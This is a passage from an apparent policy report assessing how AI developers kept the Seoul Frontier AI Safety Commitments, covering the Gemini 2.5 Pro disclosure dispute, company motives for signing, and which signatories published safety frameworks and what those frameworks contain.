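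| 29 August | 157 | Google named three outside testers and confirmed that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute |

On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. Days earlier, according to TIME, Google had made it available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They were right, because the word "deploy" would mean very little if a company could exclude a release of this size by labelling it experimental.

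Google responded to the letter by saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But it told TIME that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release.

#### Commitment I

The parliamentarians wrote that Google had committed to testing models before deployment with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". Their wording merges two sentences of Commitment I. The company must assess a model before deploying it, and its assessments should consider outside results as appropriate, but the text does not explicitly require those results before release.

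Google said in April that it had completed internal evaluations before the release, and nobody produced evidence that it had not. Commitment I does not require a company to publish its assessments. It is fair to criticise Google for giving the UK institute access too late for its findings to influence the decision to release the model, but Google's home government is the US government. A breach of Commitment I is therefore unproven, and PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the commitment's "spirit".

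#### Commitment VII

Google published some safety information, but late. The first model card was six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Detailed results, published 34 days after the model's release, showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, which users might reasonably have wanted to know at the start.

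Commitment VII sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it complied in April. But transparency is much less useful once the public is already using a model, and Google invoked neither of the two exceptions in its replies to Fortune and TIME. The delay was poor practice and fits badly with the commitment's purpose, though it is hard to call it a clear breach of the wording.

Some press coverage made the commitments sound stricter than they are. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both wrote that signatories had promised to "publicly report" risk assessments as well as capabilities. The phrase comes from the preamble's list of best practices, where it covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Both articles also wrongly dated the May summit to February. The complaint about the missing model card was stronger under the 2023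 White House commitments, in which Google had promised a report, with safety evaluations, for every significant new release within scope. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope.

#### Commitment VIII

The parliamentarians' case was strongest on the disclosure of outside testing. In April, Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. The first model card did not mention outside testers, and the updated card did not name any. According to PauseAI, Google's technical reports up to June still did not identify the testers or disclose whether governments had taken part.

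PauseAI called this an explicit violation, while Nolan and Kahn had written more cautiously that Google was "potentially" in violation. The cautious wording is better, because Commitment VIII does not oblige a company to answer journalists, and Google could argue that a general account of how it works with outsiders was enough. But merely mentioning outside testers hardly explains *how* they took part, and for five months Google did not publicly explain what role governments had played in testing its leading model. Since the commitment includes the words "if at all", Google could have met that part of it with one sentence stating that no government had tested the model before release.

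The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. The Commitments require none of this, though each requirement would have made the dispute easier to settle.

In July, a member of parliament asked what assessment the technology department had made of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied.

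Other companies had similar records to Google's. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August, according to TIME. PauseAI UK's director told the magazine that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models performed better on many tests. That argument is defensible under the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

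### How often companies disclose enough to check

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied the American pledge more systematically. They divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no requirements, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence that each of sixteen companies had met them. They counted only information the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and requirement. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

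OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last, at 13.3%. The average was just over 50%. Of the ten companies that also signed the Seoul commitments, Inflection scored lowest, at 36.7%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The article gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which would also be a sensible test for Commitment VI.

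A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, and a company may have kept the others without disclosing it. Seoul signatories have less room for this defence, because the transparency requirement in Commitment VII covers Commitments I to VI. A signatory that publishes nothing about its internal governance, for example, has to rely on one of the two exceptions.

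Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done, for instance six months after signing. The Seoul text set a date for publishing a framework, but not for reporting whether the company had followed it.

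## Why companies agreed to sign

Although no law required it, twenty companies accepted a pledge that could in theory stop them from building their most valuable products. Their motives matter in judging the Commitments because they affect how the companies behave later. A company that signed because it feared dangerous models should keep its word even when doing so hurts its business, while one that signed for publicity is likely to do the visible parts and neglect the rest. The evidence consists of public statements, recollections by people close to the process, and positions that companies later took on regulation, which is not enough to establish any single company's motive.

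### What the companies said

The thirteen companies quoted in the UK Government's press release had all agreed to the same two pages but described them very differently.

| Signatory | Speaker | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | David Zapolsky | A long effort to set global norms; transparency about managing risks |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Its own policies, red-teaming and work with outside experts |
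| Cohere | Aidan Gomez | Misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight |
| G42 | Kiril Evtimov | Joining a coalition for safe and responsible AI |
| Google DeepMind | Tom Lue | Best practices among leading developers; the value of summits |
| IBM | Christina Montgomery | Effective regulation combined with corporate accountability |
| Inflection AI | Reid Hoffman | Managing the most severe risks |
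| Meta | Nick Clegg | Open models; simpler international initiatives |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | Its own work since 2016; adapting frameworks as science advances |
| OpenAI | Anna Makanju | Wider use of practices like its own Preparedness Framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Najwa Aaraj | Open-source language models; safety and prosperity |
| xAI | Dan Hendrycks (adviser) | Basic standards as a foundation for domestic regulation |
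| Zhipu | Peng Zhang | Aligning artificial general intelligence with human values |

None of the thirteen mentioned thresholds or the promise to halt, although the government put that promise near the top of its release. The people who praised those parts of the text, such as Bengio and Barnes, worked outside the companies. Clegg, Aaraj and Zhang did not mention the Commitments.

Companies write such statements to suit the occasion, so they are weak evidence of motive. They are stronger evidence where a speaker departs from the government's message. Gomez was encouraged that the industry was focusing on "the most pressing concerns", by which he meant problems such as misinformation and bias. The examples of severe risk that ministers gave the next day were weapons and loss of control. Cohere's later framework also emphasised everyday harms. Makanju was "particularly glad" that the Commitments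 emphasised refining approaches alongside the science, which the revision clause covers. Clegg hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives", which suggests Meta wanted fewer overlapping sets of rules.

### How governments recruited them

No official or company negotiator appears to have published an account in English of who drafted the Commitments, which companies refused to sign, or what wording changed. Descriptions of who was behind the text also differ. The UK Government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the companies' agreement, while Singer calls the Commitments "industry-led". AGORA's entry for the two governments' text classes it as a private company's proposal.

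The basic idea goes back to early 2023, when METR formulated the first version of what it would ask of companies, with input from advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, according to METR's policy director (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). The British government had published its own version by October 2023, so whoever drafted the Seoul text had a template.

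The closest thing to an organisers' account is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), who held a workshop with representatives of the organisers of earlier summits. They explain that a head of government's personal interest raises a summit's prestige, and the officials preparing it can use that visibility to obtain commitments. The regular schedule also helped, because governments in Seoul could ask companies to present their frameworks at a meeting already planned in Paris.

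This account of how the governments gained leverage is plausible, but it concerns the summits in general and does not describe talks with any particular company. Its thirty authors were also not neutral. Four had praised the Commitments in the British press release, two worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI.

The governments had their own reasons for seeking signatures. The UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, said it was working with other governments to agree in advance which harms to worry about and how to detect them. It wanted to define "red lines", abilities that nobody should want AI models to have, and company thresholds would give governments a starting point.

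### A low price at the time of signing

The simplest explanation is that signing required very little new work from the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the Commitments aligned "with steps we have already taken" and listed ten safety practices it already used. Because OpenAI volunteered this statement, it is good evidence that the company expected few immediate changes.

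The if-then structure of the commitments also made them easy to accept. Painter points out that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off, or who doubt the danger altogether, have little reason to object to an if-then policy. If they are right, no model will reach the thresholds and the policy will never require anything drastic. Executives who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same text.

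Companies without a framework had more work to do, but they could get help. METR advised many of them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave some signatories feedback on their drafts, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In November 2024, GovAI and the UK institute held a conference where about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed how to write and apply the frameworks.

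Companies signed before they had agreed on what a framework should contain. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, every member of the developers' association joined the Commitments. The Forum set out to develop a shared understanding of the elements of a framework only afterwards, and it listed "what should a coherent safety framework entail?" among the field's open questions. Companies could therefore hardly have worked out everything the Commitments would require of them when they signed.

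Meeting the commitments was likely to become harder. OpenAI acknowledged in its statement that its next frontier model would require more time for testing before major launches and stronger security, which would eventually have to resist sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had put its first set of stricter safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that the measures it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to carry out alone. Small companies could reach that point sooner. Painter recalls hearing that a start-up with 30 employees might have to take its whole team off research to meet advanced security requirements.

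If companies signed mainly because signing required little of them, we would expect them to have kept the easy promises, such as publishing a document, and to have started rewriting the harder ones as their models approached the thresholds. This explanation fits OpenAI and Google best. It fits Anthropic less well, which had already taken on similar obligations in 2023 without being asked by any government.

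### Bringing rivals to the same standard

A company that already spends money on safety is better off if its competitors have to do the same. OpenAI's Makanju came close to stating this motive in the press release when she valued the Commitments for "promoting broader implementation" of practices like her company's own. Lue of Google DeepMind similarly hoped that the Commitments would help establish best practices among leading developers.

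Anthropic has described this strategy more fully than any other signatory. It hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to improve their safeguards, and that such policies would become industry standards or inform laws. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic gave these reasons for its own policy, not for signing in Seoul, but the Seoul pledge served the same purpose by committing fifteen other companies to publish frameworks.

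The Commitments were poorly suited to burdening smaller competitors, which would be a less flattering explanation for why the leading companies signed. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a rival can keep its costs low by choosing undemanding ones. The Chinese developers that later competed most strongly with the American leaders did not sign. Companies that wanted to impose heavy costs on rivals would have gained more from a law.

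Leaders with this motive would probably push for common minimum standards, criticise signatories that fall behind, and become less willing to make sacrifices alone if competitors do not follow. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR to develop the original idea of responsible scaling policies and now works at Anthropic, gives some support for the last point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he never wanted responsible developers to slow down by themselves while others carried on.

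Karnofsky wrote this while defending changes to Anthropic's policy, so his account could reflect what he needed to argue in 2026. But METR's original proposal, which he quotes, supports him. METR suggested that companies could reserve the right to continue if rivals' progress made the risks unacceptably high anyway, provided they told their staff, board and government that continuing was no longer safe. The Seoul text has no such exception. Either the companies accepted a stricter promise than METR had recommended, or they assumed the revision clause would release them from it.

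### Reputation, access and allies inside the company

A summit with heads of government offered companies good publicity, and OpenAI particularly needed it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling future AI, had resigned days before the summit, complaining that safety had been given lower priority than products. On the day the commitments were announced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the actress Scarlett Johansson over a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers, but he insisted that it was not based on hers, the AFP news agency reported.

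OpenAI's bad week cannot explain its decision to sign, despite the suggestive timing. Governments do not usually recruit sixteen companies in a few days, and OpenAI had made similar promises to the White House a year earlier. The bad week better explains why the company also presented a long list of its safety practices when it signed.

Access to governments is harder to separate from publicity. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI reported on its promises from Bletchley and Seoul in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) and looked forward to "engaging with world leaders" at the summit. A large developer would presumably have lost some influence by staying away, but no company has said so, and governments would probably have wanted to talk to OpenAI and Google whether they signed or not. Access mattered more to companies such as Inflection or Cohere, which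 had less influence of their own.

Some of the pressure to sign may have come from inside the companies. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening the position of safety teams there. In Painter's account, managers tend to see the teams that build new models as the source of products, and safety work as a pleasant extra. But once a company has promised to have certain protections ready before its models reach a given level, a shortage of security engineers can delay the next product, which gives managers a reason to hire them. Anthropic also hoped that its policy would act as a "forcing function" on its own staff, and says it sped up the development of filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons.

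These accounts come from people who promote such policies, but they are more informative than the press statements because they describe specific changes, and Karnofsky also lists drawbacks. He worries, for example, that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security improvements.

A company that signed mainly for publicity would probably release documents around summits and lose interest when attention moved elsewhere. If safety staff had pushed for the decision, the company would probably keep spending on tests and security between summits for as long as those staff kept their influence.

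### Delaying regulation or preparing for it

Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, told the UK Government that the Commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio said that regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Of the thirteen company statements, only Hendrycks's and IBM's mentioned regulation. The other companies' silence on it is compatible with the opposite motive of showing lawmakers that the industry can govern itself.

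Within three months of the voluntary Seoul commitments, Meta, Microsoft and Google were opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made safety measures for the most powerful models a legal duty. All three sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024). Opponents focused on its testing requirements and other safety provisions, and argued that the cost of compliance could cripple start-ups.

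Business groups cited voluntary commitments to argue against SB 1047. In August a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that many of its members had signed the White House commitments because they preferred a national approach over separate state rules. In September a coalition cited the same commitments when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, in a letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024). The coalition also offered to support an executive order or a different bill the following year, perhaps based on standards from the American AI safety institute. Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

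The two letters are direct evidence that companies' representatives used a voluntary pledge to resist a law. They are only indirect evidence about Seoul, because both relied on the earlier American pledge, and a trade association can make arguments that some of its members would not. The Seoul signatories were also divided over SB 1047. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, publicly supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

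Voluntary promises later helped a law pass in California. A State Senate press release said SB 53, which became the state's frontier AI law, would codify the voluntary commitments of developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and put the whole industry on an equal footing. Anthropic sees this law, New York's law and the European code of practice as the kind of result it wanted from its own policy.

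OpenAI took a position between support and opposition. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom to recommend that California avoid duplicating the requirements of similar democratic governments (OpenAI, 2025). It had just announced that it would sign the European code, which it said already contained requirements similar to many under discussion in California. By then the company was arguing that complying with one set of rules should count in several places, as Clegg had hinted for Meta in Seoul.

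A company can therefore sign both to delay regulation and to prepare for it. It may oppose an early, demanding bill, then accept a later one that mostly requires what it already does. Karnofsky similarly hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a "floor" for regulation if politicians became serious about AI risk. If they did not, he thought the policies might be the best available. Opposing a law that added little to its own promises would be the clearest sign that a signatory wanted only to delay regulation.

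### A text that left companies in charge

Companies kept control of the thresholds, the tests and the final decision. This probably made it possible for such different signatories to agree, since a single limit acceptable to Anthropic, Samsung and a state institute in Abu Dhabi would have taken far longer to negotiate. In the UK Government's release, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the Commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves".

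The best evidence that a company valued this flexibility is Makanju's remark about refining approaches. Smith's comments about adapting frameworks add a little support. Neither shows that a company would have refused a stricter text. Without earlier drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell whether companies asked for phrases such as "as appropriate" or officials included them from the start.

Companies that signed because of this freedom would be expected to write widely differing frameworks and to use the revision clause readily. But an honest company would also revise its framework as the science improved, so a reader has to look at the direction of the changes to tell the two apart. A company learning from evidence should sometimes tighten its limits, while one that mainly wants freedom will loosen them whenever they begin to affect its products.

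### Naver and Samsung

The South Korean government was co-hosting the summit, and having no Korean signatories would have been embarrassing. Its ministers also presented safety as good business. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market" at the forum on the second day, according to The Korea Times. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the summit by video that his company would join international efforts to create safe, innovative and inclusive AI.

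Pressure from the host government cannot fully explain why companies signed. Six Korean companies joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, but only Naver and Samsung also agreed to the Commitments. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao did not, although their government was also the host. Organisers may not have invited these four, or the companies may not have regarded themselves as frontier developers. If national prestige was the main motive for Naver and Samsung, their interest should have faded once the summits moved to other countries.

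### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42 had a strong reason to look trustworthy to Americans. It needed advanced American chips, and the American government was worried about its past links with Chinese companies. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's Brad Smith got a seat on G42's board. The two companies also made a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. A month later, Smith and G42's Evtimov endorsed the Commitments in the press release.

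The sequence and Evtimov's emphasis on joining a "coalition" both fit the idea that G42 signed to reassure its partners. But the agreement with Microsoft was binding and came first, so the voluntary pledge could have added only a little reassurance. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft or the American government asked G42 to sign. A company with this motive would likely write a framework that resembles those of its American partners and pays special attention to security, since the American government's main fear was that technology would leak to China.

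The Technology Innovation Institute seems to have had a different motive. Aaraj used her statement to promote open-source models, which suggests that the institute wanted to be recognized as one of the "global AI players" she mentioned. It got that recognition when the commitments were announced, so this motive gives little reason to expect much effort afterwards.

### Zhipu and the later Chinese signatories

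The organisers wanted Chinese companies to sign because a pledge about the most advanced AI would be limited without one of the two leading countries in the field. Singer does not name the companies the organisers approached before the summit or say how they responded. The law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies took part, because their countries take different approaches to regulating technology.

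Zhipu received unusual attention as the only Chinese company to accept the commitments. The UK Government's release named it and the Technology Innovation Institute before any American company. This was valuable publicity for a start-up that few people outside China knew. Zhipu may have signed to raise its standing abroad, but that is an inference, because Zhang's statement gives no reason for signing. If Zhipu also hoped for goodwill in Washington, signing did not keep the US Commerce Department from adding the company to its list of restricted foreign buyers in January 2025.

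MiniMax and 01.AI endorsed the Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 and joined the Seoul list about six weeks later. The domestic pledge had official backing, which may have made it politically safer to sign a foreign one. Singer describes a similar pattern in which China launches a domestic initiative shortly before it joins a similar international one, because policies with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

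It did not persuade everyone, since fourteen of the seventeen companies that endorsed the Chinese text in December have never joined the Seoul list. It is also unclear which audience the two companies cared about more. If they mainly wanted customers and investors abroad, they would have published safety frameworks in English that foreign readers could compare with those of American companies. They would have focused on the reports requested by the Chinese think tank if approval at home mattered more, since the Seoul Commitments do not require those reports and foreigners may never see them.

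## Which signatories published a safety framework

The signatories' only duty with a deadline was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Anyone can check compliance without access to a company's models. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published such a framework, ten of them by the deadline. Only six of the twelve frameworks contain all the main elements called for in Commitments I to IV. The other eight signatories have published either nothing or a document on a different subject.

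| Signatory | Document | First published | By the deadline? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Yes | Version 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework added May 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.1, 2026 |
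| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | Yes | Original version, December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Yes | Original version, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Yes | Replaced by Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes | Original version, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Yes | Original version, December 2025 |
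| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes | Revised 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes | Original version, December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025; final 20 August 2025 | Draft only | Replaced June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 2025 | Unclear | Original version, December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance practices | – | No | No framework on severe risks |
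| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | – | No | No framework on severe risks |
| Mistral AI | None | – | No | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | – | No | None by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | None | – | No | None known |
| Inflection AI | None that METR counts | – | No | None known |
| MiniMax | None | – | No | None known |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | No | None known |

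The table starts from METR's list. In December 2025, the list included twelve published frameworks and six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR placed IBM and Samsung in neither group because each had published something other than a safety framework.

Other counts differ over whether those two companies' documents qualify as safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that did not publish one. Zhang and colleagues count eight, which is the better figure because the Commitments call for a framework "focused on severe risks" and neither company's document is one. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) reports that twelve companies published their frameworks in 2025. Twelve is the correct number of companies, but five of them had first published in 2023 or 2024.

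### What companies had ready by the deadline

Five frameworks existed before 2025, and five more appeared in February, around the time of the summit. METR dates its list of published policies to 8 February, two days before the summit opened. NVIDIA had joined the Commitments only on 7 February, too late to be reasonably expected to meet the deadline. It probably missed it, since its framework comes last in METR's list, which seems to be in order of publication.

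The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published a tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline on the quality of their policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

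The figure of ten can be misread because it includes both Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a framework that the group considered incomplete. Six of the original signatories had no framework on severe risks at that point, which probably explains the six Fs. The grades are a matter of opinion, and the tracker's creator advised readers not to take them too seriously. They are still useful as an early record because the group assessed the documents within days of the deadline, before companies had time to revise them.

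Some of the documents published that month also had escape clauses. Meta promised to protect high-risk models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google, which revised its framework at about the same time, wrote that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies published frameworks, as they had agreed to do in Seoul, but with these clauses they promised less than they had agreed to there.

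### xAI's draft and final version

xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, according to the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than six months after the deadline. xAI could argue that the preamble does not rule out publishing a draft. A draft does not commit a company to much, though, and the purpose of the deadline was to have working policies in place by the summit.

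The two versions also differed in substance. Stelling and colleagues point out that the draft included specific thresholds for what a model could do, and that the final version left them out. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, its leading model, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Commitment II asks companies to set thresholds so that test results can constrain them, and dropping a threshold after a model has crossed it defeats that purpose. xAI may have had an innocent reason for the change, since it had never adopted the draft as policy and may have decided that the tests were a poor measure of danger. But if the draft counts as xAI's framework for meeting the deadline, the revision clause also applied to it, and xAI owed the public an explanation.

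xAI's descriptions of its own progress were generous. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published in July 2025, the company answered that its framework was published and that it was in the process of implementing it. Only the draft existed at the time. In the same survey xAI reported four full-time technical staff on its safety teams, one of whom worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. By the institute's next survey, in late 2025, xAI rated the framework "substantially implemented".

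### Whether Z.ai has a framework

Sources conflict on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a safety framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's December 2025 list includes Zhipu among the companies that had not published one.

The institute's entry for Z.ai appears to have come from the company itself. In the full survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Z.ai chose the answer "Published & Implementation in progress", as it had in July. The institute's entry for Anthropic included a note that the information came from the company's survey response, but the entry for Z.ai had no such note, so readers could easily take it for an independent finding.

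Z.ai has since changed its answer. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, the company selected "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute now lists the framework as unpublished and recommends that Z.ai publish one. A company has no reason to deny having a document that would improve its grade, so METR was almost certainly right.

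Z.ai may have had an internal document in mind when it gave the earlier answers, since the survey offered no option for a framework that was in use but unpublished. In all three surveys, Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying regulators if tests showed a model exceeding its threshold for unacceptable risk, a policy that would require some kind of threshold. If such a document exists, Z.ai could still meet its Seoul commitment to publish a framework, though late, by releasing it.

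Z.ai's lack of a framework matters more than that of most other companies without one, because its models are closer to the frontier. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. In hacking and biology, the model was only a few months behind two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the test. With a framework, outsiders would at least know what results would lead Z.ai to hold a model back.

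### The other companies without one

**Mistral** had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in 2026. The institute gave it an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine companies it assessed. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Officials may therefore see a framework that the public cannot, but that would not meet a promise to publish one. The company's leaders also seem unconvinced that safety frameworks are worthwhile. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics".

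Zhang and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that 01.AI and MiniMax had not published frameworks either, so none of the three Chinese signatories had kept this promise. They also cited a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Outsiders therefore often have neither a safety policy nor the test results that might partly make up for its absence.

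**Inflection** is a less clear case. Wang and colleagues cite a page on the company's website, "Our policy on frontier safety", but METR does not count it as a framework. To meet the Seoul terms, the page would have to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what Inflection would do if a model reached them. Inflection has had less reason to write a new policy since Microsoft hired most of its staff, although the Commitments have no exemption for companies that stop competing to build frontier models.

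**The Technology Innovation Institute** has published nothing that METR counts, although it releases its models' weights.

**IBM and Samsung** each published a related document. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both still owe a safety framework, though they could say that they build no frontier models and that a document about weapons or loss of control would have little to do with their business. The commitment also covers companies behind the frontier, and Magic, Naver and Cohere all published frameworks without having a leading model.

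For all of these companies except Mistral, the newest evidence is METR's December 2025 list and the 2026 papers that give the same names. One of these companies could have published a framework since then without attracting much attention.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

A company could publish a document on time and still leave out most of what it had agreed to. METR recorded which of nine common elements each framework contained as of December 2025. The table shows the elements closest to Commitments I to IV alongside the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the same twelve companies.

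| Company | I: When to test | II: Capability thresholds | III: Mitigations | IV: Conditions for halting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 21% |
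| Google | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development and deployment | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Deployment only | 18% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safeguards and security | Deployment only | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Safeguards and security | Development only | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and security | Development only | 11% |
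| Naver | Yes | No | Safeguards only | Deployment only | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | Safeguards and security | Neither | 8% |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine of METR's elements. The other six each lacked at least one element that the Commitments call for, most often a condition for halting either development or deployment. Several companies have since changed their terms for halting, so the column on halting describes the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025.

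Cohere's framework is the furthest from the Seoul text, clearly addressing only Commitment III of the four in the table. Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, because research on how likely these dangers are was still immature. That is a fair reason to be unsure where to set a threshold, but it does not explain why the framework has no process for a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

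METR records whether a framework contains an element, while Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how fully each company had developed it. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a subject the company did not mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another the fourth, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

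In the newest version of the paper, revised after February 2026 and different in some details from earlier ones, the scores run from 8% to 34% with a median of 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups of criteria. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion from the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, for example, although other industries have long experience with it.

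These scores do not measure compliance with the Commitments. The researchers adapted their criteria from other high-risk industries and called them an aspirational benchmark. The Seoul text does not require an internal auditor or a chief risk officer, so a company could keep every promise in it and still score poorly. The results are more useful for comparing companies, though the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

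Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they did, which explains some surprising results. For instance, Meta scored slightly higher than Google, while two other assessments that also considered research and model documentation put Google well ahead. Meta's framework described specific ways a catastrophe could happen, whereas Google's relied more on discretionary wording.

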